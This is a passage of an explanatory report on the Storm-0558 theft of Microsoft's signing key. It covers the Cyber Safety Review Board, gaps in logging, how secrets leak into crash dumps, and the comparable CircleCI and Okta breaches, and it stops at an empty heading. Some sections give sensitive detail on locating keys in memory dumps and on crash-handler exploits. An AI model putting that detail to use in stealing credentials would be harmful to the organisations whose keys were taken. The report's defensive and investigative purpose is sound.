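Critics worried about conflicts of interest on the Board before it finished its work on Microsoft. Tarah Wheeler, the head of a cybersecurity compliance company, told a Senate hearing in January 2024 that members who could profit from an investigation of a competitor should have to step aside, The Washington Times (2024) reported. She called this "a bare minimum". *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, proposed appointing some full-time members and creating a robust public process for handling conflicts.

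The Board already had recusal rules. CISA said government ethics lawyers decided whether a member had to stay out of a review, for example because it involved a competitor's products. At the June hearing, Smith said it was "probably a mistake" to have people who worked for competitors on the Board. He also doubted that the next company the Board approached would "be as willing as we were to share everything".

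Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, replied that members from Microsoft's competitors had been recused from the findings, the final report and the recommendations. The Board's list of participants supports his claim. The four private-sector members listed came from Truist Bank, Verizon, the Silverado Policy Accelerator and the Center for Internet Security, none of which is a major rival of Microsoft in cloud services.

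Microsoft's competitors influenced the report as witnesses. Smith told the House Committee on Homeland Security he did not believe the Board had shared with Microsoft what its rivals said about their own security. If he is right, Microsoft could not challenge the comparisons before the Board used them. This is a fair complaint about procedure, but it does not affect the Board's findings on the theft, which relied mostly on information from Microsoft.

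Government members could have conflicts as well. CISA, the FBI and the NSA all gave evidence to the Microsoft review and had officials on the Board. Such an arrangement might make a board reluctant to criticise how those agencies responded. In Senate testimony, Trey Herr discussed how to keep the Board independent of both industry and government interests (Herr, 2024).

Smith had accepted responsibility in writing for every issue the Board raised, but he disputed one central finding when Rob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, questioned him. The Board had concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away" from the policy Bill Gates set in 2002 of putting security ahead of new features. Smith said it had not. He thought the problem was that Microsoft had hired so many security experts that other employees felt they could leave security to them. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red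 lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described him as accepting responsibility at times while also deflecting criticism.

Security professionals were broadly positive about the Board's work, according to TechTarget's *Infosec professionals praise CSRB report on Microsoft breach*. On the question of how the key was lost, the Board's most valuable result was getting Microsoft to admit publicly, without a subpoena, that the September post was wrong. A subpoena would probably not have solved the main problem, because the logs no longer existed.

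### The Board since January 2025

The Trump administration removed the Board's members on January 20, 2025, its first day in office. TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move* reported that Benjamine Huffman, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees in a memo that cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The memo did not formally abolish the committees.

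Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Board was investigating Salt Typhoon at the time, a China-linked group that had hacked nine US telecommunications companies. Four Democratic senators later wrote that the order had "effectively terminated" that review. The Microsoft report was therefore the last the Board completed, after reviews of the Log4j software flaw and the Lapsus$ hacking group.

*Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reported that the department had still not announced new members by November 2026. In 2025 Garbarino, who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked the department to review the Board's structure before reviving it, because he saw no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. The Board's charter was due to expire in September 2025 unless the department renewed it.

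Interest in a replacement for the Board grew in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and an NSA network all had outages within six days. Officials did not blame hackers for any of them. Microsoft wrote its own account of its failure, and no federal agency has published a report on the outages together. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) called the Board "an imperfect mechanism" but argued that its independent reports had been valuable and that nothing had replaced it.

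Members of Congress have introduced two bills to create a successor. In September 2026 Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that could subpoena witnesses. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board of five members, appointed by the president for five-year terms and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. It would investigate hacks by AI agents that affected federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses, without assigning legal fault.

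Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the other bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on November 17. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. Both bills went to committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its session ends on January 3, 2027.

When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft was still searching its network for copies of the 2016 key and working through the 46 hypotheses. The Board now has no members, so it can no longer ask what Microsoft found.

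## Which logs existed and which were missing

Investigators have good records of how Storm-0558 used the 2016 key, but none of how the group got it. The State Department detected the intrusion through its mail logs, and Microsoft used its records of signed tokens to find the other victims.

### The log that exposed the intrusion

The State Department detected the group through a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to the contents of Exchange Online mailboxes. According to the CISA and FBI advisory, the log covers access from any program and over any connection protocol.

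According to Microsoft's documentation, when a program opens individual messages, the log lists each message's ID and groups everything opened within two minutes into one entry. It also records the network address and the type of program. When the desktop version of Outlook copies mail to a computer, the log lists only the folders, because a separate entry for every message would make it enormous. Microsoft tells investigators to assume that an intruder who copied a folder this way has everything in it.

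State's security staff had spent three years dealing with unusual access to mailboxes. They used the log to list every application that normally opened the department's mail, and wrote rules that alerted them to departures from that pattern. On June 16, 2023, one of these rules, which the department called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times because an application that did not normally read mail at State was doing so. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the staff rated the alert as moderate and investigated it.

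The log showed that something unusual was reading mail, but not that the tokens were forged, and Microsoft needed ten more days to work out how the mail was being read. Without that first clue, the intrusion might have continued for much longer. CISA and FBI knew of no other audit log or event that would have detected it.

The State Department could see the MailItemsAccessed log only because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence for government agencies, which included a premium audit product. Few, if any, of the other victims had such a licence. CISA advised federal agencies to search their own logs for the same signs, but only those with G5 could do so. Microsoft has since moved the log into its standard audit product, and CISA announced that the default retention period would rise from 90 to 180 days.

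The licence alone would not have been enough to detect the intrusion. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail because it is so large, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. Another victim with the same licence but no rule like Big Yellow Taxi could have logged the whole intrusion without noticing it.

### Could the group have avoided the log?

Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) described the group as "keenly aware" of its targets' logging policies, so it would presumably have avoided being logged if it could.

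When CISA recreated the attack, it tested whether the group could have avoided generating MailItemsAccessed entries. CISA did not have the key, so it generated similar tokens in Outlook Web Access and used them to download email through the same interface as the group. Investigators later examined the group's tools and confirmed that CISA had accurately imitated everything except the forging of the tokens. CISA concluded that the group could not have avoided generating the entries. This is strong evidence because CISA ran the test itself instead of relying on Microsoft's description of the log.

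The test does not show that the log captured every stolen message. According to Petri's guide for administrators, *Interpreting the Office 365 MailItemsAccessed Audit Event*, if a mailbox generated more than a thousand of these events in less than 24 hours, Exchange Online stopped recording them for that mailbox for the next 24 hours. An older version of Microsoft's guidance, *Investigate compromised email accounts using Purview Audit (Premium)*, put the share of mailboxes affected at under 1% and told investigators to assume that some access to those mailboxes had gone unrecorded.

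A thief downloading mail in bulk is much more likely to reach such a limit than an ordinary user is. No public source says whether any of State's mailboxes hit the limit. Microsoft's current guidance does not mention the limit.

State, the best-equipped victim, also learned of one compromised account only from the disk of a server the group had rented. The Board does not explain why State's own monitoring had not found that account.

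### How Microsoft found the other victims

In organisational accounts, the signature of a consumer key was enough to expose the group. Forged tokens were harder to detect in personal accounts, such as Hotmail, because genuine tokens for those accounts are also signed with a consumer key. However, Microsoft's login system signed nothing with this particular key after Microsoft revoked it, so any new token with its signature had to be a forgery. The Board reports that this signal let Microsoft identify the group's activity with high confidence.

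The group's failed attempts to use the revoked key helped Microsoft determine how far the group's access had reached. Microsoft also obtained the malware that the group used to sign tokens, which helped Microsoft decide what to search for in its logs. Microsoft believes it found the exact number of people targeted.

That count depends on how far back the logs went and which services recorded the signing key. The signal would also have been harder to use on older logs, from years when Microsoft's own system still signed real tokens with the 2016 key. The Board does not say when the system last did so.

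Other companies whose applications trusted the key were in a worse position. They could search their logs for the key's ID, which appears in the header of every token it signed, but few had recorded it. For applications that accept only organisational accounts, Wiz suggested looking instead for tokens that named Microsoft's consumer login system as the issuer, a detail that applications record more often. This would have missed forged tokens that named an organisation as the issuer, as those used against enterprise mail did.

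In September 2023 Wiz advised organisations to search their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. Wiz relied on Microsoft's crash-dump explanation, which Microsoft had not yet corrected, and assumed that the group might have had the key for two years. Few customers could have followed the advice with Microsoft's audit logs, which were kept for 90 days by default. With that retention, a search that September would have reached back only to June 2023, shortly before the State Department discovered the breach.

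### What outsiders could not check

When Microsoft identified a victim without a premium licence, it turned on enhanced logging but could not supply entries for the weeks before, because it had never collected them.

The Commerce Department was one of these victims. Microsoft first said the group had gained access there on June 21, then corrected the date to June 6. The corrected date is 17 days before Microsoft warned the department and more than a week before State noticed anything. Commerce had no MailItemsAccessed history of its own that could have revealed the error. The June 6 date must have come from some other record, which the Board does not describe.

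Microsoft told Commerce that some of its information came from logs that only its internal teams could use. Commerce asked for those logs to assess the damage itself, including any effect on its subordinate bureaus. Microsoft gave Commerce portions of its audit logs and a list of network addresses to search for. The Board found that this incomplete data limited Commerce's assessment.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also had trouble verifying Microsoft's claims about earlier activity, because the British victims lacked enhanced logging. Microsoft first reported three affected British accounts and later found more victims. CISA got detailed briefings from Microsoft but only limited access to the company's forensic evidence about Storm-0558's servers.

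The Board's report contains no sign that Microsoft misled these agencies about the email thefts. The Commerce correction made the breach look worse, which suggests that Microsoft was reporting what it found. But these agencies had to take Microsoft's word for the kind of dates and numbers that State could at least partly check for itself.

### When the email thefts began

The May 15, 2023 start date that Microsoft gave for the intrusion is doubtful because the company kept logs for only 30 days. When the State Department contacted Microsoft on June 16, the logs would have gone back to about May 17. May 15 is therefore about the earliest date Microsoft could have found in them, and an intrusion that began in April might have looked the same.

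Microsoft's list of the group's servers provides some separate evidence. Microsoft identified some of the group's proxy servers, which hide where traffic comes from, by how they responded to connections and by their security certificates. The earliest server on the list dates from March 9, so the list goes back further than 30 days. The first server that the group set up specifically to use tokens appears on May 15. If the group had been running such servers in April, Microsoft might well have found one.

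This makes a start in mid-May more likely but does not prove it. Microsoft wrote that the group "shifted" to the dedicated servers around that date, which could mean it had used tokens from other machines before. The Board is also inconsistent about the date. It wrote that the group gained access to email on May 15, but also that Microsoft's logs showed the first malicious activity days after the group set up its servers.

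### Why there is no record of a crash dump

The start date of the email thefts is uncertain by weeks or perhaps months, while the date of the key theft is uncertain by years. Microsoft does not have even a partial log of the key theft.

A logging blind spot is a way of copying or reading a secret that leaves no usable record. It has four possible causes: nobody recorded the event, the record expired, the record did not show that a secret was involved, or the investigator could not see the record. If the key did leave in a crash dump, as Microsoft once believed, any of these could explain why nobody has found evidence of it.

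Microsoft could have logged every request to the system that stored the key and still had no record of the key being copied into a crash dump. Suppose the signing program requests the key at 9:00 and the key store logs the request. The program keeps the key in memory to sign tokens all day. At 14:00 it crashes, and the operating system copies the program's memory, including the key, to a file. This requires no request to the key store, so the log still contains one routine entry from 9:00. An engineer or a thief can open the file a week later and read the key, again without any request to the store.

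To follow the key after the crash, Microsoft would have needed logs of the dump's creation, its transfer to the debugging environment and every later attempt to open or copy it. Microsoft has not said whether it kept such logs in 2021. Even these logs would not have recorded what someone did with the file after copying it to their own computer. Similarly, MailItemsAccessed cannot record what a thief reads offline after downloading a mailbox.

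A hardware security module is a device that keeps the key inside and signs tokens on request, so the key never enters the program's memory. Wiz recommended these devices because they keep keys out of crash dumps, though it acknowledged that Microsoft's scale might have made them impractical.

The only explanation Microsoft has given for the missing logs is that they expired. In September 2023, it cited "log retention policies", which suggests that useful logs once existed, but it did not say which logs it meant or how long it had kept them. Its March 2024 correction did not say whether the expired logs would have covered routes for the theft other than a crash dump.

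Some evidence from 2021 survived. Microsoft could tell the Board that the group had opened SharePoint documents that year and had replayed an engineer's token. Either Microsoft kept those records longer, or it saved them during an earlier investigation. The Board describes Microsoft as "reexamining" the engineer's case in 2023, which suggests an earlier examination but does not establish one. If Microsoft did investigate in 2021 or 2022, it could have saved the debugging environment's logs before they expired.

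If a complete log of file transfers had survived, it might show an engineer moving a dump to the debugging environment, which Microsoft did not prohibit at the time. The entry would not mention a key, because staff believed the dump did not contain one. If the group later opened the dump through the engineer's account, the log would show the engineer's account opening a file intended for debugging.

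An investigator could learn what the file named in such an entry contained only by finding it and looking inside. Microsoft describes the same process for stolen email, in which the log gives message IDs and the investigator must retrieve the messages to see whether they were sensitive. If staff had deleted the dump, an investigator could prove very little from its name in a log.

Commerce and the British agency could not see the email logs. Any log of the crash dump would have belonged to Microsoft, so the company's own investigators could probably have seen it, but nobody else could look for it.

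Microsoft's missing logs are a separate problem from its criticised practice of charging customers extra for forensic data, although SecurityWeek connected the two. The premium licence covered logs of a customer's own mail, and no customer could have bought logs of Microsoft's signing system or debugging environment. Free mail logs would have helped Commerce understand what it had lost, but nobody could have used them to learn how the key was stolen from Microsoft.

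Public evidence does not show which of these explanations applies, and more than one could. For example, a key-store log might have expired before June 2023 and been useless anyway because it never covered the dump. Keeping logs for longer solves only the problem of expiry.

### How long Microsoft would have had to keep its logs

The table shows what would have survived if Microsoft stopped deleting old logs on June 16, 2023, the day State reported that year's intrusion. It is based on two unproven assumptions: that the group stole the key during the known intrusion of April to August 2021, and that Microsoft had a log that would have shown the theft.

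| Retention period | Oldest surviving record | What survives from April to August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | June 16, 2022 | Nothing |
| 24 months | June 16, 2021 | Mid-June onward |
| 30 months | December 16, 2020 | Everything |

With 24 months' retention, Microsoft would have had records for about half of the period. If the theft was equally likely on any day in that period, the chance of still having the relevant log entry would be about 50%. The chance would be slightly lower if Microsoft had kept deleting logs until June 26, when it realised that someone had its key, because it would have lost another ten days of records. To cover the whole period from April 1, it would have needed to keep logs for about 26 and a half months.

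Keeping logs for 30 months is realistic. CISA and the FBI noted that a White House budget office rule already required federal agencies to keep their Microsoft audit logs for that long, with the first 12 months in readily searchable storage and the next 18 in cheaper long-term storage. The rule did not require Microsoft to keep its own logs that long.

If someone had copied the key into the debugging environment years earlier, even 30 months of logs might not have been enough to explain how it got there. In that case the logs might have shown the group opening a file in 2021, but not who had put the file there or why.

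The Board's recommendation to keep key logs for as long as a key is in active use, and for at least two years after it expires, would deal with that problem if cloud providers started counting from the right date. For the 2016 key there are three candidates:

- Microsoft planned to retire the key in March 2021. Counting from then, it could have deleted the logs in March 2023, three months before State discovered the intrusion.
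- The certificate that Wiz recovered expired on April 4, 2021. Counting from then, Microsoft could have deleted the logs in April 2023, about ten weeks before the discovery.
- Microsoft revoked the key in late June 2023. Counting from then, the logs would have lasted until late June 2025, two years into the investigation.

Under either of the first two dates, Microsoft could have deleted the record of a theft in the summer of 2021 before it was two years old, while its services still accepted tokens signed with the key. That would have defeated the purpose of the rule. The recommendation also covers the whole time a key is in active use, but a company could read that condition too narrowly as well, since Microsoft called this key "inactive" when services still trusted it.

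A safer rule would count the two years from when the last service stops accepting the key's signatures. Under that rule, Microsoft would have had to keep more than nine years of logs for this key, from 2016 to 2025.

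## How secrets get into diagnostic files: experiments, software flaws and other breaches

Microsoft has no file or log showing that the 2016 key left its production environment in a crash dump, but such a leak is, in general, technically possible. Windows and Linux both copy programs' memory into files by design, and researchers have recovered keys from copies of memory. Within a year of each other, two other companies lost secrets to intruders, one from a running program and the other from diagnostic files.

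### What goes into a dump

A program that signs tokens in software needs the private key in its memory. If the program crashes, the operating system may copy the key into a file, depending on how much memory it is set to save. Administrators can change this setting.

When Windows itself fails, the whole computer stops, often with a blue screen. According to Microsoft's *Generate a kernel or complete crash dump*, Windows then writes the contents of memory to the paging file, a file on the system disk that it otherwise uses as overflow for memory. By default, Windows saves the finished dump as Memory.dmp in the Windows folder. Microsoft's *Varieties of Kernel-Mode Dump Files* lists five settings for how much the dump contains, from 64 KB up to a complete dump. Larger dumps are more likely to reveal the cause of a crash, but they take longer to write, and a server cannot restart until the dump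 is written.

Microsoft's *Memory dump file options* recommends the kernel dump for most purposes. It includes the memory of the operating system's core and drivers but not that of ordinary programs, so it would normally omit a key held by one of those programs. According to the same page, a new complete dump overwrites the old one. On a server set to write complete dumps, a dump from April 2021 would have lasted only until the next one was written, unless someone had moved it.

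A single program can also crash while Windows keeps running. Microsoft described this kind of crash in its signing system. Windows can save a dump of that program alone, but Microsoft's *Collecting user-mode dumps* notes that this feature is off until an administrator turns it on. By default, Windows then keeps up to ten dumps and replaces the oldest once it reaches that limit. Dumps of background services go into a folder belonging to the account that runs the service. Microsoft has not published the settings of its signing system.

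On Linux, a crash usually begins with a signal, a short message that the operating system sends to a program when, for example, the program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access. Some signals make Linux end the program and save an image of its memory, according to Linux man-pages' *core(5)* (2026). By default, this image includes the program's working memory, where a key would normally be.

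Linux traditionally saves a crash dump in the folder the program was working in. Many Linux systems now pass the dump to a handler called systemd-coredump, which typically compresses it and stores it in a central folder, where by default only the administrator account, root, can read it. Setting the maximum dump size to zero normally prevents a dump, but Linux does not enforce this limit when it passes dumps to a handler. An administrator relying on it therefore also needs to check what the handler does.

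| Type of dump | Memory it includes | Would it contain a key held by a signing program? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, small | 64 KB, including the error code, a list of drivers and details of the process that stopped | Very unlikely |
| Windows, kernel or automatic | The core of the operating system and its drivers | Not normally |
| Windows, active | Less than a complete dump, but similar information for most purposes | Probably |
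| Windows, complete | Everything in physical memory | Yes, if the key was in physical memory at the time |
| Windows, one program | Depends on the type the administrator chose | Yes, in a full dump |
| Linux, one program | The program's working memory, by default | Yes, unless the program excluded it |

Both systems can make such a file without a crash. In Windows 11, a user can right-click a running program in Task Manager and save its memory, and Microsoft's ProcDump tool can do so automatically when a program hangs. On Linux, the debugging command gcore also saves a running program's memory. Microsoft's leading hypothesis no longer requires a crash, so it would cover a file made in any of these ways.

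When someone copies a crash dump to another location, the access rules there replace those of the original machine. In Microsoft's theory, this is how a secret from the production environment could be read from a stolen corporate account.

According to its manual, systemd's crash dump handler on Linux deletes dumps after a few days by default. The handler also records each crash in the system log, but log entries and dumps expire independently, so an investigator may find one without the other. If Microsoft's signing system worked in a similar way, it would not be surprising for both the dump and its log entry to be gone within two years.

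### Keeping secrets out

Programmers can tell both Windows and Linux to leave a block of memory out of a dump, although these features were mainly meant to save space. The Linux kernel's *coredump* change was intended to stop QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, from dumping all of those machines' memory. Its developer mentioned security-sensitive programs only as another possible use. Microsoft's example for *WerRegisterExcludedMemoryBlock* is a game that leaves its textures out of error reports. That function applies to reports made by Windows Error Reporting, and Microsoft does not promise that other dump tools will leave out the same memory.

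Both functions must be given the location of the block of memory, so they protect a key only if the programmer knows about every copy. A cryptographic library might make a temporary copy for a calculation, for instance, and a program that loaded the key from a file might still have the file's contents in memory. In *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation*, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues wrote that very little was known about how well software limits the time sensitive data spends in memory. They built TaintBochs, a simulator of a whole computer that marks sensitive data and tracks where it goes.

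Researchers have also tried to remove secrets from crash reports automatically. Broadwell, Harren and Sastry (2003) described Scrash, a tool that rewrites C programs to keep sensitive data out of their crash reports. A developer marks a variable, such as a password, as sensitive, and Scrash keeps that data in a separate part of memory that it can remove from the report. The researchers found that this slowed programs only slightly and required little work from the developer. But Scrash requires the program's source code, and someone must first identify the secrets.

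Scrash leaves some clues in crash reports. Suppose a program runs one piece of code if a password starts with a lower-case letter and another if it does not. A crash report that shows which piece was running reveals something about the password, even if the password itself has been removed. Broadwell and colleagues decided to ignore such clues, because removing them could mean removing the list of functions the program was running, which engineers need to find the fault. This compromise is sensible for a signing key, since one such clue would hardly help a thief work out a number hundreds of digits long.

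Broadwell and colleagues were more worried about what happens to crash reports afterwards. Twenty years before the Microsoft breach, they warned that a company could face bad publicity or legal liability if someone broke into its store of crash reports. Scrash was mainly meant to protect data after the dump existed, particularly in such stores. If Microsoft's theory is right, its debugging environment was one of them.

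Desensitization, a later tool from Georgia Tech, instead tries to identify the data engineers need to diagnose a bug or an attack, and removes other data. This is safer for secrets that nobody has thought to mark, but it may remove something engineers need. Ren Ding, one of its developers, said the tool's security depended on earlier methods of detecting attacks, and that developers could add new methods as they became available.

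*Crashing Privacy* analyzed leaked crash reports collected from a web browser over six years and found more than 20,000 session and token IDs, 600 passwords and 9,000 email addresses. The reports came from users' own computers, where the browser's developers could not control what people typed. Secrets should be much easier to keep out of a signing server's crash reports, but the study is good evidence that they reach crash reports in ordinary use, without an attacker causing the crash.

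One way to avoid having to identify secrets in dumps is not to keep the dumps at all. SUSE's *Using systemd-coredump* guide describes a setting that logs crashes without storing the memory, partly to help companies comply with privacy law. However, engineers then lose memory contents they might need.

The other is encryption. Microsoft's *About dump encryption* describes a Windows feature that encrypts each dump with a new key, then encrypts that key so that only the holder of a particular private key can open the file. Administrators have to switch this on, and Microsoft tells them to turn off Windows Error Reporting, which cannot read encrypted dumps. An encrypted dump could have moved from the production environment to the debugging environment without exposing a signing key to everyone there. But an engineer has to decrypt the dump before studying it, and an intruder using that engineer's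 account might be able to read it too.

### Finding a key in a copy of memory

A thief with a dump still has to find the key, which might be a few hundred bytes in a file of several gigabytes. This is easier than it sounds because keys look more random than most of the data around them, as Shamir and van Someren pointed out in *Playing 'Hide and Seek' with Stored Keys* (1999). As the Dartmouth computer scientist S.W. Smith summarised their point, anyone who can look through memory can clearly distinguish the keys.

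A simple way to measure this is to count the different values in a short stretch of bytes. A byte can have any of 256 values. In 64 random bytes, the expected number of different values is 256 × (1 − (255/256)^64), or about 57. The same length of English text contains roughly 20. A program can slide a 64-byte window through a dump and flag each place where the count is unusually high. A secret exponent of 2,048 bits, a common size for RSA keys, takes up 256 bytes, so it would show up as a run of high counts.

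This method produces false alarms, because compressed images and encrypted data also look random. RSA keys allow an exact test. Programs usually store the private key together with two large prime numbers whose product is the public number n. Anyone who knows n can treat each stretch of the dump as a number and check whether it divides n with no remainder. If n were 3,233 and the dump contained the numbers 17, 40, 61 and 92, only 61 would pass, because 61 × 53 = 3,233. The primes in real keys are about 300 digits long, so a chance match is practically impossible.

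Microsoft published n for the 2016 key, as it does for all its signing keys. If the group had the right dump, it could have confirmed that the key was inside without contacting Microsoft or trying to sign anything.

Researchers have recovered keys from worse copies of memory than a crash dump. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) showed that, contrary to widespread belief, the memory chips in most modern computers kept their contents for several seconds after the power went off, even at room temperature and even after being removed from the computer. This was long enough to restart a machine and copy its memory, and the researchers used such copies to defeat several popular disk-encryption systems.

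The contents of memory decay once the power is off, so a copy made this way can contain errors. A crash dump avoids this problem because the operating system copies the memory while the power is still on. Halderman and colleagues also needed physical access to the computer, whereas a thief can download a crash dump from another country.

### Why credential scanning can miss a key

If a dump containing the key did get past Microsoft's credential scanning, we can only guess why, because Microsoft has not explained how its scanner worked.

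Many scanners search for text patterns. A private key saved as text usually comes between two lines that identify it, and a scanner can search for those lines. In memory the key is a number with no such label. For example, a short number might be stored as the four bytes DE AD BE EF, written here in hexadecimal. Base64, the text encoding normally used in key files, turns these bytes into the characters 3q2+7w==. Some programs store the same number in reverse order, as EF BE AD DE. A scanner that recognises keys by their text format would miss both binary versions.

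Searching for random-looking data instead would catch more keys, but it would also flag much of an ordinary dump, because memory holds a lot of compressed and encrypted data, which also look random. Staff who receive thousands of false alarms are likely to make the scanner less sensitive. A scanner may also skip very large files or fail to unpack compressed ones.

A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a dump is safe to move. If a scanner missed, say, nine out of ten keys in binary form, a clean result would lower the odds that a file contained such a key by only 10 per cent.

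Searching for one known key is much easier. When Microsoft searched its network after the breach, it knew which key the attackers had stolen and presumably still had a copy, so it could look for those exact bytes or use the division test. Such a search could still miss the key in an encrypted dump, but it is a better test than the general scan that supposedly missed the key in 2021.

### Race conditions in Linux crash handlers

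Microsoft first blamed a race condition for the key's presence in a crash dump, then withdrew that explanation. Race conditions are nonetheless a recurring problem in crash-handling software. On May 29, 2025, the security company Qualys (2025) disclosed two in Linux crash handlers. CVE-2025-5054 affects Apport, Ubuntu's crash handler, and CVE-2025-4598 affects systemd-coredump, the default handler in Fedora and in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10.

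Some Linux programs have more privileges than the person who starts them, for example to check a password. If such a program crashes, its dump may contain secrets, so the crash handler must not give that person access. To decide who may read the dump, the handler looks up the crashed process by its ID number. But Linux reuses these numbers, so if another process took over the number before the handler had finished checking, the handler could apply the new process's permissions to the crashed process's dump.

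An attacker would already need access to the machine to exploit this. In tests on Ubuntu and Fedora, Qualys researchers obtained password hashes, the scrambled passwords that Linux stores to check logins.

Qualys' *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025) also reports another fault in systemd-coredump. Linux marks some processes to show that ordinary users should not be able to read their memory, but systemd-coredump did not check for the mark. The researchers used this fault to read the memory of several background services, and obtained half of the private key that an SSH server, which handles remote logins, uses to prove its identity. Of the published experiments described here, this comes closest to what Microsoft suspected, because the researchers got part of a server's private key from a dump.

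The repair requires handlers to respect the mark in every case before they let an ordinary user read a dump. Kernel developers also gave handlers a way to refer to the crashed process itself instead of just its number, so that a handler can tell when another process has replaced it. They added this while Qualys was still coordinating the disclosure, and it first appeared in version 6.16, according to the Linux manual. Administrators who could not update immediately could turn off dumps for privileged programs, but then they would have none to study if those programs crashed.

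Opinions differed on how serious the flaws were. Qualys warned that attackers could extract passwords, encryption keys or customer data. Octavio Galland (2025), writing for Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, rated their severity 4.7 out of 10 in *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*. He wrote that the demonstrated attack had "limited real-world impact" because it leaked only hashed passwords. That assessment is fair for Ubuntu's own handler, but it does not cover the partial SSH key that the researchers obtained through systemd-coredump, which Ubuntu uses only if an administrator installs it.

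Apport's developers knew about this type of race condition and had repaired it several times, but they still left a way for it to happen. Qualys listed four earlier write-ups, on flaws numbered from 2015 to 2021, in which researchers had exploited the same kind of process replacement in Apport. The developers had added checks to stop this, but one piece of code ran before the checks did. Qualys also found that one of the checks gave no real protection.

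Qualys's work makes it more plausible that a timing fault in dump handling went unnoticed at Microsoft. But the Linux flaws affected who could read a dump, and neither version of Microsoft's account describes that effect, so the work does not support either version in particular.

### CircleCI: keys taken from a running program

CircleCI builds and tests software for other companies, so it stores many of its customers' passwords and keys. In December 2022 an intruder stole some of them. CircleCI (2023) traced the theft to malware on an engineer's laptop, which the company's antivirus software had not detected. The malware infected the laptop on December 16 and stole a session cookie, a small file that keeps a person logged in. Because the engineer had already logged in with a second factor, the intruder could use the cookie without providing one.

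This engineer's job included creating tokens for access to production systems. The intruder used those privileges to look around on December 19 and to copy customer data out on December 22. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the intruder also extracted the encryption keys from a running process.

Encrypting the stored data did not help, because the intruder had enough access to take the keys from the memory of a program that was using them. CircleCI does not mention a crash dump in its report or explain how the intruder extracted the keys. The intruder may have saved the process's memory to a file or read the keys directly.

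The CircleCI attack began like the one in Microsoft's theory, with an engineer's compromised device and a stolen login. The important difference is that the account taken over at CircleCI had access to production systems. If the barriers around Microsoft's production environment worked, an intruder could not simply have repeated the CircleCI theft there.

CircleCI also had better records. A customer reported suspicious activity on December 29, a week after the theft, when the evidence was still fresh. The company used its login, network and system logs to determine how the intruder got in and which day they took the data. It could not tell whether the intruder had used the stolen keys at other companies, because any record of that would be in those companies' logs. When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of such access.

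### Okta: tokens taken from diagnostic files

The breach at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, is the clearest confirmed case of a thief using secrets from diagnostic files to get into accounts. When a website malfunctions, support staff may ask a customer to record the traffic between the browser and the site. The recording, called a HAR file, can include the customer's session token. Anyone who gets the file while the token is still valid may be able to take over the session.

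Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury (2023), reported in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an intruder had access to the support files of 134 customers, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, from September 28 to October 17, 2023. The intruder used tokens from HAR files to hijack the sessions of five of those customers.

The intruder had got in with the username and password of a service account, which is meant for software instead of a person. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's password to that profile. Bradbury thought the intruder had most likely got the password by compromising the employee's Google account or personal device.

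The software company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on September 29, the day after the intrusion began. Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password, much as Microsoft at first suspected malware on its customers' devices. The security company BeyondTrust also reported suspicious activity on October 2. Okta investigated for 14 days without noticing that someone was downloading files from its support system.

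The system had logged the downloads, but Okta's investigators missed them at first because they checked only the logs linked to support cases. When someone opened a file from within a case, the system recorded one type of event, linked to that file. The intruder instead used a separate Files tab, which produced a different type of event with a different record ID. On October 13, BeyondTrust gave the investigators a suspicious network address. They could search for it regardless of the type of event, and this led them to the downloads.

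Okta did have a usable record, so this was not strictly a logging blind spot, but for two weeks the effect was the same. After shutting the intruder out, Okta discovered that logs for the final hours of access had arrived late. It found more stolen files in them and had to revoke more tokens.

Okta corrected its account again in late November. Its investigators had rerun the reports that the intruder generated in the support system to see what each one contained. They later noticed that one file the intruder downloaded was larger than their own version, Cyber Security Hub's *IOTW* reported. The intruder's version contained the names and email addresses of everyone who used that support system, according to an Okta statement quoted by Security Affairs. The size of the download had been on record from the start, but nobody had compared it with the rerun report.

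Okta later announced that an outside forensics firm, Stroz Friedberg, had found no evidence of further malicious activity. Okta offered the firm's report to customers and partners.

The Okta breach resembles what Microsoft suspects happened to its 2016 key. In both cases, a file made to investigate a fault carries a secret into a system where more people can read it, and an intruder with a stolen login finds it there. However, a HAR file records web traffic rather than a program's memory, and its tokens normally give access to one person's session for a limited time. The 2016 key worked for years and could open accounts all over the world.

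Okta could identify the stolen files, read them and see the tokens inside. Microsoft has no such file, so these precedents show that its suspected route was possible, but not that the attackers used it. They also make some other explanations more plausible. The 2016 key could have been stolen from memory without a dump, as CircleCI's keys apparently were, or from a file unrelated to a crash, as Okta's tokens were.

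## Microsoft's reported repairs and how they have been tested

Microsoft does not know how Storm-0558 got the 2016 key. It has tried to protect its signing keys against many kinds of theft and to limit what a thief could do with one. Most of this work belongs to the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that Microsoft launched in November 2023. The company published progress reports, with its own completion figures, in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026.

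### What Microsoft says it has changed

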